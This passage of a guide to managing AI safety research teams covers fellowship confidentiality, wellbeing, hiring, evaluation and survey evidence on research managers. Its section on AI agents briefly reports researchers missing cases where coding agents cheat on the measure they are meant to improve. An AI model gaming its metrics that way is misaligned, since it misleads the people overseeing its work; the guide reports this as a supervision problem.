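The manager should also say who can open the shared meeting notes. Many fellows will assume that only two people can, when the whole program team may have access.

These rules will sometimes be hard to apply, as when a fellow says, "Please don't tell my mentor, but I haven't run anything for two weeks." The manager can keep the reason private but can't write that the work is going well. A fair response is to tell the fellow that the next note will have to report no new results, and to offer help with telling the mentor first. The fellow may be upset, but less so than if the manager had promised to keep quiet and then broken the promise.

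Many programs will have a confidentiality policy, or legal duties that override any private agreement, so a new manager should ask about these before meeting anyone. A manager in a company or institute who also writes performance reviews can't offer the same privacy and should say so.

### Where coaching ends

Fellows often doubt that they belong on a program. ERA's managers countered this by pointing out how rigorous the application process had been. Rocket and colleagues say that imposter syndrome and undiagnosed conditions such as ADHD can hold back promising researchers. A manager can help with imposter syndrome by giving honest, specific praise, but should leave diagnosis to a clinician, even when the symptoms look familiar.

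The cause of low motivation is harder to identify. It may be the work, for instance if the fellow privately thinks the project has failed. Some of MATS's 2024 extension fellows struggled with motivation and others felt isolated, though nobody left early. The manager can try changing something for a week or two, such as setting a smaller goal, suggesting a day off or finding the fellow a desk near other people. If nothing improves, or if the fellow has stopped sleeping or eating properly, has panic attacks, or can't do ordinary tasks, the manager should encourage them to see a doctor or therapist and offer to help arrange it. If a fellow talks about suicide or seems to be in immediate danger, the manager should stay with them, contact emergency or crisis services, and tell the person at the program responsible for safety.

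One winter fellow said their manager's emotional support had really mattered, "not in, like, a therapy way", especially to a group member who was struggling with emotional stability. This kind of support is well worth giving, but it becomes a problem if the weekly conversation makes an untreated illness just bearable enough that the person puts off treatment.

Demand is also uneven. About 15% of the summer 2023 fellows accounted for most of the meetings with MATS's Community Manager, who also referred people to clinics. Without someone in that role, one unwell fellow can take up much of a manager's week and leave very little time for the other five. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* lists the emotional strain of managing others among the main drawbacks of the job. Programs should have the names of local doctors, therapists and crisis lines ready before the fellows arrive,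 and check what their insurance covers, particularly for people from abroad.

### Reviewing difficult cases together

A manager with six fellows may see a serious conflict only once or twice a year. In London, Holmes ran weekly sessions called "RM Exchange", where MATS managers could learn from each other's anonymized cases. He also helped the managers he supervised with questions about their fellows and mentors. Such help is particularly useful to new managers, and some ERA fellows saw their managers' lack of seniority as a drawback.

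A manager could describe a case to colleagues in four or five sentences and ask one question, such as whether to contact an unresponsive mentor without the fellow's permission. The colleagues could first ask about the facts, then each say what they would do. If they all agree at once, the manager has probably left out whatever made the case difficult.

In a small office, removing a fellow's name won't always hide who they are, because everyone may know which fellow works on lie detection and has a mentor in California. The manager should change details that don't matter to the question, leave out health information unless the fellow has agreed to share it, and skip the session if someone in the room will help decide on that fellow's extension. Fellows should hear about the sessions in their first week, along with the other confidentiality rules.

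## Managing a permanent research team in a lab or institute

An employee who picks a dull project may be stuck with it for two years, while a fellow would be done with it after ten weeks. A good researcher will probably find another job before the two years are up.

After its 2023 fellowship, ERA compared managing fellows with ordinary research management. It wrote that ordinary research managers focus heavily on keeping talented people, so they want researchers to stay satisfied over a long period, which usually means that the researchers keep growing and are regularly excited by their challenges. A fellowship of eight to twelve weeks leaves less time for this. ERA also gave little thought to how its fellows' projects fitted into a larger plan, because the fellowship favored no particular agenda and mainly aimed to improve the researchers. The comparison is only a sketch, since ERA had first-hand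 experience of fellowships but took part of its account of ordinary management from a book.

These differences affect the advice a manager gives. Suppose a researcher wants to spend a month learning a new method. A month is nearly half of a fellow's program, so the manager should usually advise against it. On a permanent team, the new method could make up for the lost month within a year.

A fellow can also follow an idea that nobody else on the program cares about, but an employee's project has to serve the team's aims, so the manager will sometimes have to turn down a good idea that would be better pursued elsewhere. Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which tries to reduce existential risks from AI, has a practice that softens this. Its members often have ideas that don't need a frontier company's resources, and the team encourages those who are interested to advise outside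 researchers on them.

Some posts fall between a fellowship and a permanent job. MATS has launched a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months and lets them take "calculated risks without fear of unconventional outcomes". A manager there has time to help someone recover from a failed first project, but still has to prepare them to leave.

### Anthropic's list of duties

The manager of Anthropic's interpretability team has five duties besides partnering with the research lead and keeping up with the technical work. These five give a better idea of an ordinary week. The examples below use the invented team of eight that studies whether language models conceal their reasoning.

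**Execution and processes.** The manager has to maintain high standards for the speed and quality of the team's work, partly by improving how the team operates. In 2024 Anthropic gave research reviews, reading groups and code reviews as examples of team processes. A research review is a meeting in which colleagues look for other explanations of a result before anyone builds on it.

If two people on the team lose three weeks to a result caused by a bug in shared code, the researchers can fix the bug. The manager should find out why nobody noticed it earlier, and might arrange for a second person to read any code that several projects use.

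Every process also takes time. A weekly one-hour meeting of eight people uses eight hours of staff time, a fifth of one person's working week. A manager who adds a research review should therefore look for something to drop, such as a reading group that nobody prepares for.

In its advertisement for the Alignment RL team, Anthropic asked the manager to improve how the team evaluates whether its methods work. This is close to directing the research, because it affects what the team counts as success.

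Managers help researchers have more impact and develop in their careers. ERA's coaching method works well for this. The manager and researcher set a goal, stated as a behavior or result with a date, then think of resources that could help and write a plan. The researcher carries out the plan and reports on it in the weekly meeting.

For example, if an engineer wants to lead projects, the goal could be to plan and run a small project with one colleague by the end of June. The resources might include a monthly conversation with the research lead and the notes from a similar project. The manager also has to persuade the research lead to set aside a suitable project, since coaching will not help if every project already has a leader.

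Managers also help researchers work toward promotion. Anthropic places its staff on internal performance ladders, which usually describe what a company expects at each level. A manager can go through the next level with the researcher and say which parts they already meet. Researchers should learn about any missing requirements before a promotion falls through.

Some employers set aside time for learning. AISI has paper-reading groups and dedicates Friday afternoons to deep learning. The manager mainly has to protect this time, because people give it up first when a deadline approaches.

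Anthropic wants its managers to find and support opportunities to work with other teams. Its Alignment RL manager would coordinate with Trust and Safety, Applied Finetuning and Alignment Science.

Much of this work involves scheduling. Suppose the team of eight finds a training method that makes a model more honest about its reasoning. The team that trains the company's commercial model works to a fixed schedule, so the manager should ask when it stops accepting changes, what evidence it will want, and who will maintain the code afterwards. If nobody asks until the paper is finished, the method may come too late for a whole generation of models. These questions will probably come up more often at Google DeepMind, where the safety team expects to spend a growing share of its effort putting its research into practice.

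The manager also reports the team's findings to leaders and other teams. Google DeepMind's job advertisement *Research Engineering Manager*, which closed at the end of 2025, includes a similar duty, reporting on project status, risks and opportunities to everyone from researchers to executives.

A monthly report could be half a page on what the team learned, what has changed in its plans, and what decisions it needs from others. Caveats tend to disappear when people repeat a result, so the manager should put the main one in the same sentence as the finding. The manager might write, "The probe caught most of the lies we planted, but we haven't tested it on lies the model comes up with itself." The research lead should check sentences like this before they go out. The manager should also report a failing project early, because leaders may be planning around its success.

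### Hiring a researcher

Anthropic expects the manager to lead recruiting, including planning, finding people who haven't applied (sourcing), and persuading people with offers to accept them (closing). In 2024 it also looked for experience in predicting staffing needs and designing the set of interviews each candidate goes through (the interview loop).

Managers need to predict staffing needs because hiring is slow. Google DeepMind's safety team says its process usually takes at least a couple of months. Getting approval and advertising the post might take another month, and the new person may need two or three more to work out their notice and move. A team that wants a new researcher in June should therefore start around the new year. Government posts can take longer. AISI appoints only people who have passed a criminal record check and basic security clearance, and some of its roles need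 higher clearance.

At Google DeepMind, applicants to the safety team send a CV, ideally with one paragraph on why they would be a good fit and one on why they want to join. Those who get through have a short screening interview, and a fairly small number go on to about four longer interviews on different topics. A very small number then meet particular teams to see where they would fit.

A manager who designs a hiring process like this has to decide what each interview is for. Otherwise, four interviewers may all ask about the candidate's best paper without finding out how the candidate reacts when a colleague criticizes their experiment.

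The manager also has to know whether the team is hiring for general ability or to fill a specific gap. Google DeepMind prefers to hire excellent people and adapt the team to them, but says it has less freedom to do this than before because the team has more ongoing responsibilities. A team with no fixed duties can hire a gifted theorist without a specific role in mind, but one that must evaluate every new model before release needs someone who will keep running the evaluations when they become repetitive.

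Sourcing matters most when the team wants a particular expert, as AISI's alignment team often does. These experts usually have good jobs already, so the manager needs to find out what would make them hesitate to move and who can answer their concerns honestly. If a game theorist worries about having to drop their own research questions, the research lead should tell them how much choice they will have over their work, because a researcher who joins on a misunderstanding is likely to leave.

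AISI also wants the manager to act as a "bar raiser", an interviewer who makes sure the team doesn't lower its standards. But after three months of trying to recruit a candidate, a manager will find it hard to say that the interviews went badly, so someone else should have a veto over candidates the manager sourced.

### The same title at other employers

OpenAI's research manager seems to do more of the science than Anthropic's. In *Research Manager, Alignment*, OpenAI describes someone who leads research projects, mentors researchers, and designs and implements ways to keep AI systems aligned. The advertisement is only a rough guide to the manager's job, because it also says OpenAI is seeking "research engineers and research scientists", so part of the text may come from an advertisement for researchers.

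OpenAI advertises a separate post for much of the project management. Its *Research Program Manager, Alignment* writes project plans, tracks work, takes on alignment and safety priorities that nobody else owns, follows up on outside collaborations, and helps with recruiting and managing the team's computing power. In another advertisement, OpenAI gives a technical lead for safety research the job of setting research directions. Anthropic at least partly separates the science from everything else, whereas OpenAI seems to separate the project management.

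Google DeepMind's arrangement looks similar to OpenAI's. Its engineering manager sets the technical vision for a team of research engineers and works with executives on research strategy. *Senior Technical Program Manager, AI Safety* describes a separate role coordinating the company's safety initiatives, including a broad portfolio of alignment research. The two roles are in different parts of the company, so the people in them may rarely work together.

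Managers at nonprofits and government institutes have additional duties. The AISI team recommends outside research projects for funding and then supervises them, so its manager may have to track the progress of researchers who work for someone else, with little influence over them beyond the next grant. At MIRI, the manager checks that the team's work fits the institute's wider goals. GovAI calls its manager the "operational backbone" of its research and asks the manager to help get the work to people who could use it.

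Because the title covers such different jobs, an applicant should ask who chooses the next project, who writes the plan for it and who signs the performance reviews. If the research manager does all three, the job is what Kuhn calls a "tech lead manager".

### Evaluating researchers when results are uncertain

A good researcher can easily have a bad year. Suppose, for illustration, that one researcher's projects succeed 40% of the time, a weaker colleague's succeed 25% of the time, and each finishes two projects a year. If the projects succeed or fail independently, the better researcher will have more successes in only 42% of years. They will tie in 39%, and the weaker researcher will have more in 19%. Even over four years, the better researcher will have more total successes only about 65% of the time.

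A manager who evaluates people by their results will therefore often reward luck. Researchers make far more decisions than they complete projects, and many of those decisions are possible to judge fairly without knowing how the project ended. The manager could ask:

- Was the question worth asking, given what the team knew then?
- Did the researcher test the riskiest assumption early?
- What did they do when the evidence changed?
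- Can anyone else use what they learned?

Reviewing a researcher's past decisions only works if somebody wrote the reasons down at the time. Once a project has failed, people tend to remember having had doubts about it. Half a page at the start and a few lines at each turning point should be enough to record the options, which one the researcher chose and what they expected to happen.

For example, Maya spends five weeks on a new way of detecting concealed reasoning. She tests its main assumption in the second week, gets an unclear answer, runs one more test, and stops. Her write-up saves another team from trying the same thing. Jonas spends the year applying an existing method to six more models and publishes a paper with unsurprising findings. A manager who looks only at results will rate Jonas higher. One who reads their notes may well prefer Maya, though Jonas's paper still has value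 and may have been what the lead asked for.

Judging researchers by their decisions has its own problems, because some people explain their choices better than they make them, and others could reason carefully for years without producing anything useful. Results should therefore count for more as they accumulate. If five of a researcher's well-argued projects fail in a row, the manager should talk with them about how they choose projects.

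The research lead can usually judge a researcher's decisions better than the manager can, but may favor people who work on the lead's favorite ideas, or blame a researcher for a question that the lead chose. Some choices belong to the whole team. For example, Google DeepMind's safety team focuses on AI systems much more capable than today's, and thinks this has probably made it late to some opportunities with current systems. A researcher who missed one of those opportunities while following the team's plan did nothing wrong.

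To get an independent opinion, the manager can ask the lead to write a few sentences about each researcher, with examples, before the two of them talk. Someone on another team who has used the researcher's work can give a third view. If the lead writes only that someone is "not very strong", the manager should ask for an example of a decision by that researcher that shows it.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
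| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes from before and during a project | Whether choices were sensible at the time | Good writers look like good thinkers |
| The research lead's opinion | Whether the science was sound | The lead may favor work on their own ideas |
| Colleagues on other teams | Whether anyone used the work | Sociable people may get credit for a whole team's work |
| Papers | That the person can finish work and convince reviewers | Quick, safe projects look best |
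| Code, datasets and tools | Help given to other projects | Few people notice it until it stops working |

Managers can be tempted to judge researchers by their papers because papers are easy to count. AISI gives "multiple spotlight papers at top-tier conferences" as an example of the academic record it wants in its alignment manager. (A spotlight is a paper the conference selects for special attention.) Counting papers is easier to justify in hiring, when the employer knows little else about a candidate, than in a review of someone the manager meets every week.

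Counting each team member's papers encourages people to split one finding into three and avoid projects that might fail. It also leaves out a lot of safety work. MIRI's governance researchers answer requests for comment from government agencies and brief policymakers, and a company team may produce an evaluation that only its colleagues see. Anthropic says it works as a single team on a few large research efforts, and when a paper has twenty authors, it is hard to tell from the list what each person did.

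A performance review shouldn't contain surprises. If a researcher keeps choosing low-risk projects and the manager wants them to take more risks, the manager should say so in March, with an example and a suggestion for the next project. The formal review in December can then describe how the researcher responded. If the problem is serious enough to threaten the researcher's job, the manager should talk to HR early, because dismissal rules vary by country.

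### What AI agents already do

Managers of research teams increasingly have to think about work done by AI instead of people. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reported that by August Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "leads" a task when it can complete most of it from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. One level lower, AI does large parts of the task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at one of these two levels, and none was fully autonomous.

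To get these figures, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI contributed, and that a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

Anthropic used its own models to rate its models' work. The raters may share blind spots with the model they rate, and they have access only to what staff wrote down. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor these metrics, which would help. The direction of the change is easier to believe than the exact figure, since rating errors alone can't easily explain a jump from under 1% to 26% in six months.

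The figure covers all of Anthropic's AI development, and the company hasn't given a separate one for its safety teams. Its use of computing power provides an indirect clue. According to Mint, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven work. If so, safety work relied on AI-driven research about twice as heavily that week as Anthropic's research did on average, at least by this measure.

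Anthropic has also had Claude do alignment research on its own. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten categories of failure, such as violating privacy. For each, it repeatedly searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. In all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public benchmarks without making the models less capable. This is a strong result for problems that already have a benchmark. But Anthropic calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", and a better score on a test of known failures doesn't show that a model is safe in situations the test leaves out.

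Agents have also changed hiring. Google DeepMind's safety team allows coding agents in all its engineering interviews and expects that most candidates who choose not to use them will fail. The team mostly cares how productive someone will be with strong agents.

Evaluation has also become harder. *Building Product in the AI Era* (2026), a guide for managers of software engineers, describes coding agents that propose a dozen code changes overnight, and performance reviews in which nobody is sure how to separate an engineer's contribution from that of the tools. The guide isn't about safety research, but research engineers use the same kind of tools. Some researchers say they already struggle to supervise a handful of agents and miss cases where an agent cheats on the measure it is supposed to improve.

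### What managers may have to do next

In most predictions about where this leads, carrying out research will take fewer resources and choosing what to research will matter more. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides alignment research into four kinds of work. Running a clearly specified experiment is the easiest to automate, and Africa expected AI to do nearly all such work within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. Open-ended work within a known field is harder to automate. He did not expect AI to replace human judgment within 18 months in turning vague worries into precise questions or deciding which directions are worth pursuing.

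Africa bases part of his forecast on second-hand reports of what people at AI companies say, and he admits there is little quantitative evidence on how well AI turns vague concerns into precise questions. Only a month before he wrote it, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development by the company's measure. He lists several developments that could overturn his forecast, such as a sudden improvement in AI's general reasoning. For the two kinds of work that depend most on judgment, he thinks the most important development would be better ways of checking claims about alignment, because they would give much faster feedback.

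Anthropic makes a similar claim in its notice for a paid Residency, which takes applications until November 22, 2026. It says that what matters most in AI research is "increasingly the ability to frame a research agenda ...". It wants professors, technical founders and senior engineers, and doesn't require a background in machine learning. This is recruitment material, but Anthropic is acting on the claim by recruiting people who may never have trained a model.

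If these predictions are right, the research lead's part of the work becomes more valuable, but the effect on the research manager is less clear. *Building AI Research Fleets*, an essay that imagines laboratories full of specialized AI agents, predicts that "everyone becomes a middle manager", with each researcher directing agents that report back and ask for guidance. Researchers would then need some of the skills that research managers have now, such as stating a goal clearly and noticing problems hidden in a report. Africa suggests that people who know how to organize groups of humans may be useful for the same reason.

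On the team of eight, the most likely change is that projects will be held up by checking results rather than getting them. If an AI agent can run forty experiments overnight, a researcher no longer needs two weeks to get a first result, but may need that long to work out which results to believe. A manager who plans projects around the time it takes to write code will get the dates wrong. In one-to-ones, it might be more useful to ask "What have you checked?" than "What did you finish?"

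Performance evaluation would have to shift in the same direction. Paper counts would be an even weaker measure of a researcher than they are now, because agents can help almost anyone produce more papers. The notes on decisions would become more useful, particularly if they record which tasks the researcher gave to agents and how the researcher checked the work. Each quarter, a manager could ask for one example of an error the researcher caught and how they found it.

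Writing down a team's plans and reasons may help its agents as well as its people. Africa, passing on an account of Anthropic's practice, says the company has identified a lack of context as one of the main things holding its agents back, and that staff deal with this partly by keeping shared documents. But an agent that can read the project notes may also be able to read the notes from one-to-ones, which makes the rules about private information more important. The manager should find out which folders the agents can open and keep anything personal somewhere else.

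The hardest problem may be training new researchers. Many develop judgment by running experiments that someone else designed and seeing what goes wrong. Africa recommends that funders stop paying mainly for people to implement other people's ideas. This makes sense if agents can do the work, but it would remove the job in which many researchers learn to recognize a bad result. A manager could ask a new researcher to do some experiments by hand, even when an agent would be faster, and explain to the research lead why the project will take an extra week.

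## Judging whether research management helps

A manager can evaluate researchers by looking at their notes, code and papers, but the manager's own contribution is spread through all of these and hard to see in any one of them. Programs have therefore mostly judged research managers by asking the people they support. Fellows and mentors clearly like having a research manager, but it is much less clear how much the research improves.

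### What fellows and mentors reported

Of the 60 MATS fellows in summer 2023, 49 used Scholar Support, the optional coaching that came before research management. They met with their coaches for an average of 3.4 hours over eight weeks. MATS asked them how large a grant would have satisfied them as much as the coaching. The mean answer was $3,705, well above the median of $750, partly because one fellow answered $40,000 and confirmed that this wasn't a typo. Fellows also reported gaining an average of 22 productive hours, with a median of 8.

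Rocket and colleagues repeated these questions after the ten-week winter program, this time asking mentors as well as fellows. They also asked both groups how much more they had accomplished because of their research managers. Of the 63 fellows, 56 completed the final survey, and 92% of those had met with a manager at least once.

| Answer | Fellows, summer 2023 (coaching) | Fellows, winter 2023-24 (research management) | Mentors, winter 2023-24 |
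| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Net promoter score | +28 | +23 | +7 |
| Equivalent grant, mean | $3,705 | $1,711 | $5,900 |
| Equivalent grant, median | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Extra work accomplished, mean | Not reported | 14% | 12% |
| Extra work accomplished, median | Not reported | 10% | 10% |
| Productive hours gained, mean | 22 | 21 | 8.9 |
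| Productive hours gained, median | 8 | 10 | 4 |

(The net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less.)

The winter fellows also rated how much each part of the program contributed to its value. The median fellow attributed a "small portion" of the value to research management, the same as to seminars and workshops, and a "significant portion" each to mentorship and the office. Individual fellows differed a lot. One experienced researcher who worked alone didn't need a manager to stay on track and thought the meetings were mostly not a great use of time. Another fellow credited their manager with resolving major problems in the group and helping shape their career.

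The fellows' answers hardly changed when research management replaced optional coaching. But the summer averages cover only people who had sought help, while the winter averages cover almost everyone, so a similar average probably means a larger total benefit in winter. The fellows who answered reported a total of 658 extra hours in summer and 1,200 in winter.

MATS also had alumni grade both cohorts' research plans, which is closer to an outside assessment. The average grade was 74 out of 100 in summer, and the median was 76 in winter. The comparison is weak because the fellows and probably some of the graders were different, and some summer fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or didn't want an extension. Still, the grades show no sign of a large improvement.

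Mentors put a higher price on research management than fellows did, although they gained fewer hours. Rocket and colleagues suggest that mentors may have better-paid jobs or value their productivity more. Only about 15 mentors answered these questions, judging by the totals and averages. They rated their manager's support 7.3 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant that time with the manager was about as valuable as the same time spent otherwise. All of them wanted to keep working with a research manager, though one wanted a different manager. But 40% of mentors with a manager suggested that the manager could use more research experience.

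The mentors' comments are in some ways more convincing than their numbers, because they describe specific changes. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after the manager passed on what the fellows had said. Another heard from the manager about small problems and dissatisfaction and dealt with them at the next meeting. This mentor thought they would otherwise have noticed these issues much later or not at all.

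ERA surveyed its 2023 fellows anonymously and most responded, but it published themes but no scores. The fellows rated research management highly overall. They often attributed much of its value to managers being proactive and available, and they appreciated introductions to other researchers and news of job openings. Some thought parts of the fellowship could have been more professional, citing problems such as urgent last-minute messages. ERA also gathered spoken feedback in case critical fellows had skipped the survey. This may have helped, though people often find it harder to criticize in person.

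MATS says managers helped more in the 2024 extension phase than in the main program, but it doesn't estimate how much more. It reports that about 75% of the extension fellows published their research in some form, including blog posts and code. Other people can check this outcome, but determining what the managers added would require the same figure for similar fellows who had less of their help.

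### One extra fellow for each manager

In MATS's recruiting post, Daniel Filan estimates a research manager's impact from a survey of fellows. Fellows estimate that research management lets them get 18% more done on average, and a manager supports about six fellows. Six times 18% is 108%, so a manager would add about as much as one average fellow. Filan says it's "plausible but not obvious" that the survey numbers can be taken at face value.

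He doesn't say which cohort the 18% comes from, and it's higher than the winter 2023-24 mean of 14%. A manager adds 0.84 of a fellow at 14%, and 0.6 at the winter median of 10%.

The mean is the right average for working out a manager's total effect, because multiplying six fellows' mean gain by six gives their combined gain. The median describes a typical fellow. But a few very high answers can raise the mean a lot. In a comment on the recruiting post, one former fellow estimated that their manager had improved their productivity and future outcomes by more than 100%. Among 56 answers, a single answer of 100% adds almost two percentage points to the mean. Such an answer belongs in the calculation only if it's an accurate estimate rather than an expression of gratitude.

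The comparison with an extra fellow also leaves out some benefits on both sides. A manager saves mentors time, whereas an extra fellow would take up more of it. But an extra fellow leaves the program as a better-trained researcher, which is mainly what MATS is trying to produce. A manager who helps six fellows finish 18% more work hasn't necessarily given them 18% more training.

### Checking 10% against ten hours

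Rocket and colleagues describe the questions about accomplishments and productive hours as functionally similar, but the answers don't match. Over ten weeks at 40 hours a week, or 400 hours, a fellow who accomplishes 10% more has in effect gained about 40 hours, four times the median answer of 10 hours. The means also differ, with a 14% gain in accomplishments equal to 56 hours and a reported gain of 21 hours.

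Both answers could be right if the manager mostly improved how fellows used their time. A fellow who drops a useless experiment in week two works no more hours but gets more done. "10%" may also just be a round number that people choose when they mean "a bit". Answering in hours makes people think of particular days, and the survey told fellows how to calculate the total (multiply the weekly gain by ten, or give the size of a one-time boost). Neither question is clearly more reliable, and the choice between them makes a large difference to Filan's result.

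| Gain per fellow | Hours gained by six fellows in ten weeks | Equivalent in extra fellows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18% (Filan's mean) | 432 | 1.08 |
| 14% (winter mean) | 336 | 0.84 |
| 10% (winter median) | 240 | 0.60 |
| 21 hours (winter mean) | 126 | 0.32 |
| 10 hours (winter median) | 60 | 0.15 |

Managers' own estimates imply that managing six fellows takes 9 to 27 hours a week, or 90 to 270 hours over ten weeks. By the median answer in hours, the fellows gain less time than the manager spends. By the mean, they gain more only if the manager's time is near the bottom of that range. If the percentages are right, they gain more in most cases. Six fellows have about two mentors, who would gain another 8 to 18 hours in total, and a mentor's hour is probably worth more than a manager's. The survey question didn't specify whether fellows should subtract the 5 to 10 hours each spends in one-to-ones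 over the ten weeks.

The dollar answers lead to a similar conclusion. Six fellows and two mentors together would value a manager at $12,000 for the whole program based on the median answers, or about $22,000 based on the means. If a manager costs the organization $100,000 a year (an invented figure), ten weeks cost about $19,000. The survey didn't measure the value of any other work the manager may do for the program.

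Fellows may not have thought very hard about the dollar amounts, though. Among those who reported gaining any hours, the grant they named worked out to about $160 per hour gained, while their stipend paid $30 an hour. Some of this probably reflects other benefits, such as feeling less alone or getting career advice. Mentors' answers came to about $690 an hour.

None of these estimates is enough on its own for an organization to decide whether to hire a manager. The surveys are good evidence that most fellows find the help worthwhile, but they leave the size of the gain uncertain by a factor of at least four.

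### What the surveys can't settle

Fellows can remember what their manager did, but they have to guess what they would have done without one. A fellow who set weekly goals with a manager might otherwise have set them alone or with a peer. Fellows in a program like MATS also have other sources of help. Among winter fellows who didn't choose mentorship as the most valuable part of the program, half chose their peers.

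Gratitude could also inflate the answers, since fellows are rating someone who has been kind to them for ten weeks. MATS was able to ask the fellow who answered $40,000 about it, so at least some of the summer answers weren't anonymous to the staff. A fellow who hopes for an extension or a job at MATS has some reason to be polite. MATS staff also wrote the retrospectives, and the winter one invites donations. This doesn't mean the staff misreported anything, and they published unflattering comments too.

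Fellows can also underestimate how much a manager helped them, because they may not notice the manager's best work. For example, if a manager introduces a fellow to someone who has already solved a problem, the fellow may never find out that solving it alone would have taken them three weeks.

Missing answers are a manageable problem in the winter survey. If the seven fellows who didn't respond had gained nothing, the mean gain would fall from 21 hours to 19, and from 14% to a little over 12%. Missing answers are a bigger problem in the summer survey, where the reported total and mean imply that only about 30 of the 49 coached fellows answered. If everyone else in the cohort gained nothing, the mean would be 11 hours instead of 22. The true figure is probably between the two.

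Rocket and colleagues tried to compare research management with more attention from the mentor. They asked fellows how much of the manager's value their mentor could have provided with the same amount of extra time, and whether the mentor would have been willing to spend it. Only 7% thought their mentor would probably or certainly have given them better support than the manager did. In the summer survey, 15% had said their mentor could have provided nearly all the value of the coaching, and 55% had said their mentor probably or definitely wouldn't have spent more time with them.

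The mentors were somewhat more optimistic about themselves. All of them thought they could have provided some of the value the manager did, and 43% said they probably or almost certainly would have spent the time. For those mentors, the manager may mainly have saved them work, and the fellows might have done nearly as well without a manager. But fellows don't always ask for help, so a willing mentor may never learn that a fellow needs it.

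### Evidence from other research organizations

Economists know little about how managers affect scientific work. The World Management Survey's *Management in Scientific Labs* project aims to measure how American research labs organize themselves. Its team, which includes economists from MIT, Harvard and Stanford, writes that current knowledge is largely limited to anecdotes, which suggest that many labs are badly managed and that the scientists who run them lack management training. The project description reports no results, so for now it is mainly a reason to be cautious about claims to know what works.

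The best evidence that managers can change research output comes from India. *Do Managers Matter?* (Choudhury, Khanna and Makridis, 2019) studied 42 public research and development labs with more than 12,500 scientific and technical staff. In 1994 a new director general, Raghunath Mashelkar, took charge of all the labs. He wanted the labs to patent their inventions and license them to companies, and he arranged for scientists to share in the licensing income. Many of the existing lab directors disagreed because they feared the labs would end up working for multinational companies. The directors approved spending on equipment, so they could prevent scientists from pursuing the new goal.

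Mashelkar couldn't simply dismiss the lab directors. He could appoint someone who shared his aims only when a director left, which happened after a six-year term or at the age of 60, whichever came first. The timing of each lab's new appointment therefore had little to do with the lab's performance. This let Choudhury and colleagues compare labs that already had a new director with labs that were still waiting, while allowing for lasting differences between labs and for changes that affected all of them in the same year.

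They found that a new director was associated with a 58% increase in patents filed abroad and a 75% increase in licensing revenue from multinationals. Scientists also published about 11% more articles. Citations rose by 22%, but that estimate isn't statistically significant.

The two main results are less certain than they look. Choudhury and colleagues measured patents after one year and licensing revenue after two, because contracts take longer to negotiate. When they measured patents after two years and revenue after one, the estimated gains fell to about 32% and 30%, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The 58% figure is significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. Choudhury and colleagues also accept that scientists may have saved up inventions until the old director left, in which case some of the gain came from earlier work.

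This study's findings apply only loosely to research managers in AI safety. The directors ran whole labs, controlled money and held a view about what the labs were for. A fellowship manager has none of that power. The study also compares directors who supported a reform with directors who resisted it, rather than labs with and without a manager. When a lab changed directors a second time, Choudhury and colleagues found no further effect. This fits the idea that the gain came from replacing a director who resisted the reform, rather than from simply having a new one.

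The study is more relevant to a company or institute whose leaders announce a change that middle managers can block. For example, leaders might tell researchers to spend a fifth of their time checking other teams' safety results. If the person who allocates computing power never approves any for these checks, the researchers will stop trying. Such an organization needs to find out whether its managers agree with the change before it hires more of them.

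Universities provide more evidence, but it is more scattered. In *Managing individual research productivity in academic organizations*, Ryazanova and Jaskiene (2021) searched for studies of what organizations can do to affect a researcher's publications. Among 7,995 search results, they found 87 papers on factors that managers could influence, and they kept the 46 that had stronger evidence of cause and effect. They had high confidence in the claims of only 8 papers and moderate confidence in the other 38.

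One of the 46 bears directly on whether to separate management from research. Murayama and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 academics in the United States and Japan. According to the review, teams published more papers when the research manager and the scientist were different people, especially if the team was large. But when one person did both jobs, the team's work was cited more. The proposed explanation is that a scientist who also manages the project is better able to follow up an unexpected finding.

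If this holds in AI safety, an organization that hires a research manager might finish more projects but fewer important ones. That would be a bad trade for a team looking for one major discovery, though perhaps a good one for a team that has to produce regular evaluations. The evidence is a one-time survey of universities, in the moderate-confidence group, and its "research managers" may have had more say over the science than MATS's do. An organization may avoid the problem if the research lead keeps full control of direction and the manager handles deadlines and careers.

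Two other findings in the review are more relevant to fellowships. Researchers in business and economics who had formal mentoring published more in visible journals, while those with informal mentors did not. This is some evidence that scheduled help works better than help people have to ask for, though the mentors weren't research managers. Another study found that doctoral training with more autonomy led to fewer publications in the short term and more in the long term. A manager who helps a fellow finish a paper in ten weeks could therefore be helping them less than it appears, if the fellow never learns to plan a project alone.

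Ryazanova and Jaskiene also warn against treating "research productivity" as a single thing, because what increases the number of papers can reduce their influence. The MATS question about accomplishing "X% more" has the same weakness, since one fellow may have been thinking of pages written and another of what they learned.

### A trial a fellowship could run

A fellowship could get a much better answer by randomly assigning fellows different amounts of research management and comparing how the fellows do. The design below is for a cohort of 60 fellows with 20 mentors.

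Half the fellows would get the usual weekly one-to-one and follow-up. The others would get one planning meeting in the first week and could request help after that, which resembles MATS's old coaching service. Giving the second group no research management would produce a clearer contrast, but few programs would want to do that. Everyone would keep access to a Community Manager and help in a crisis.

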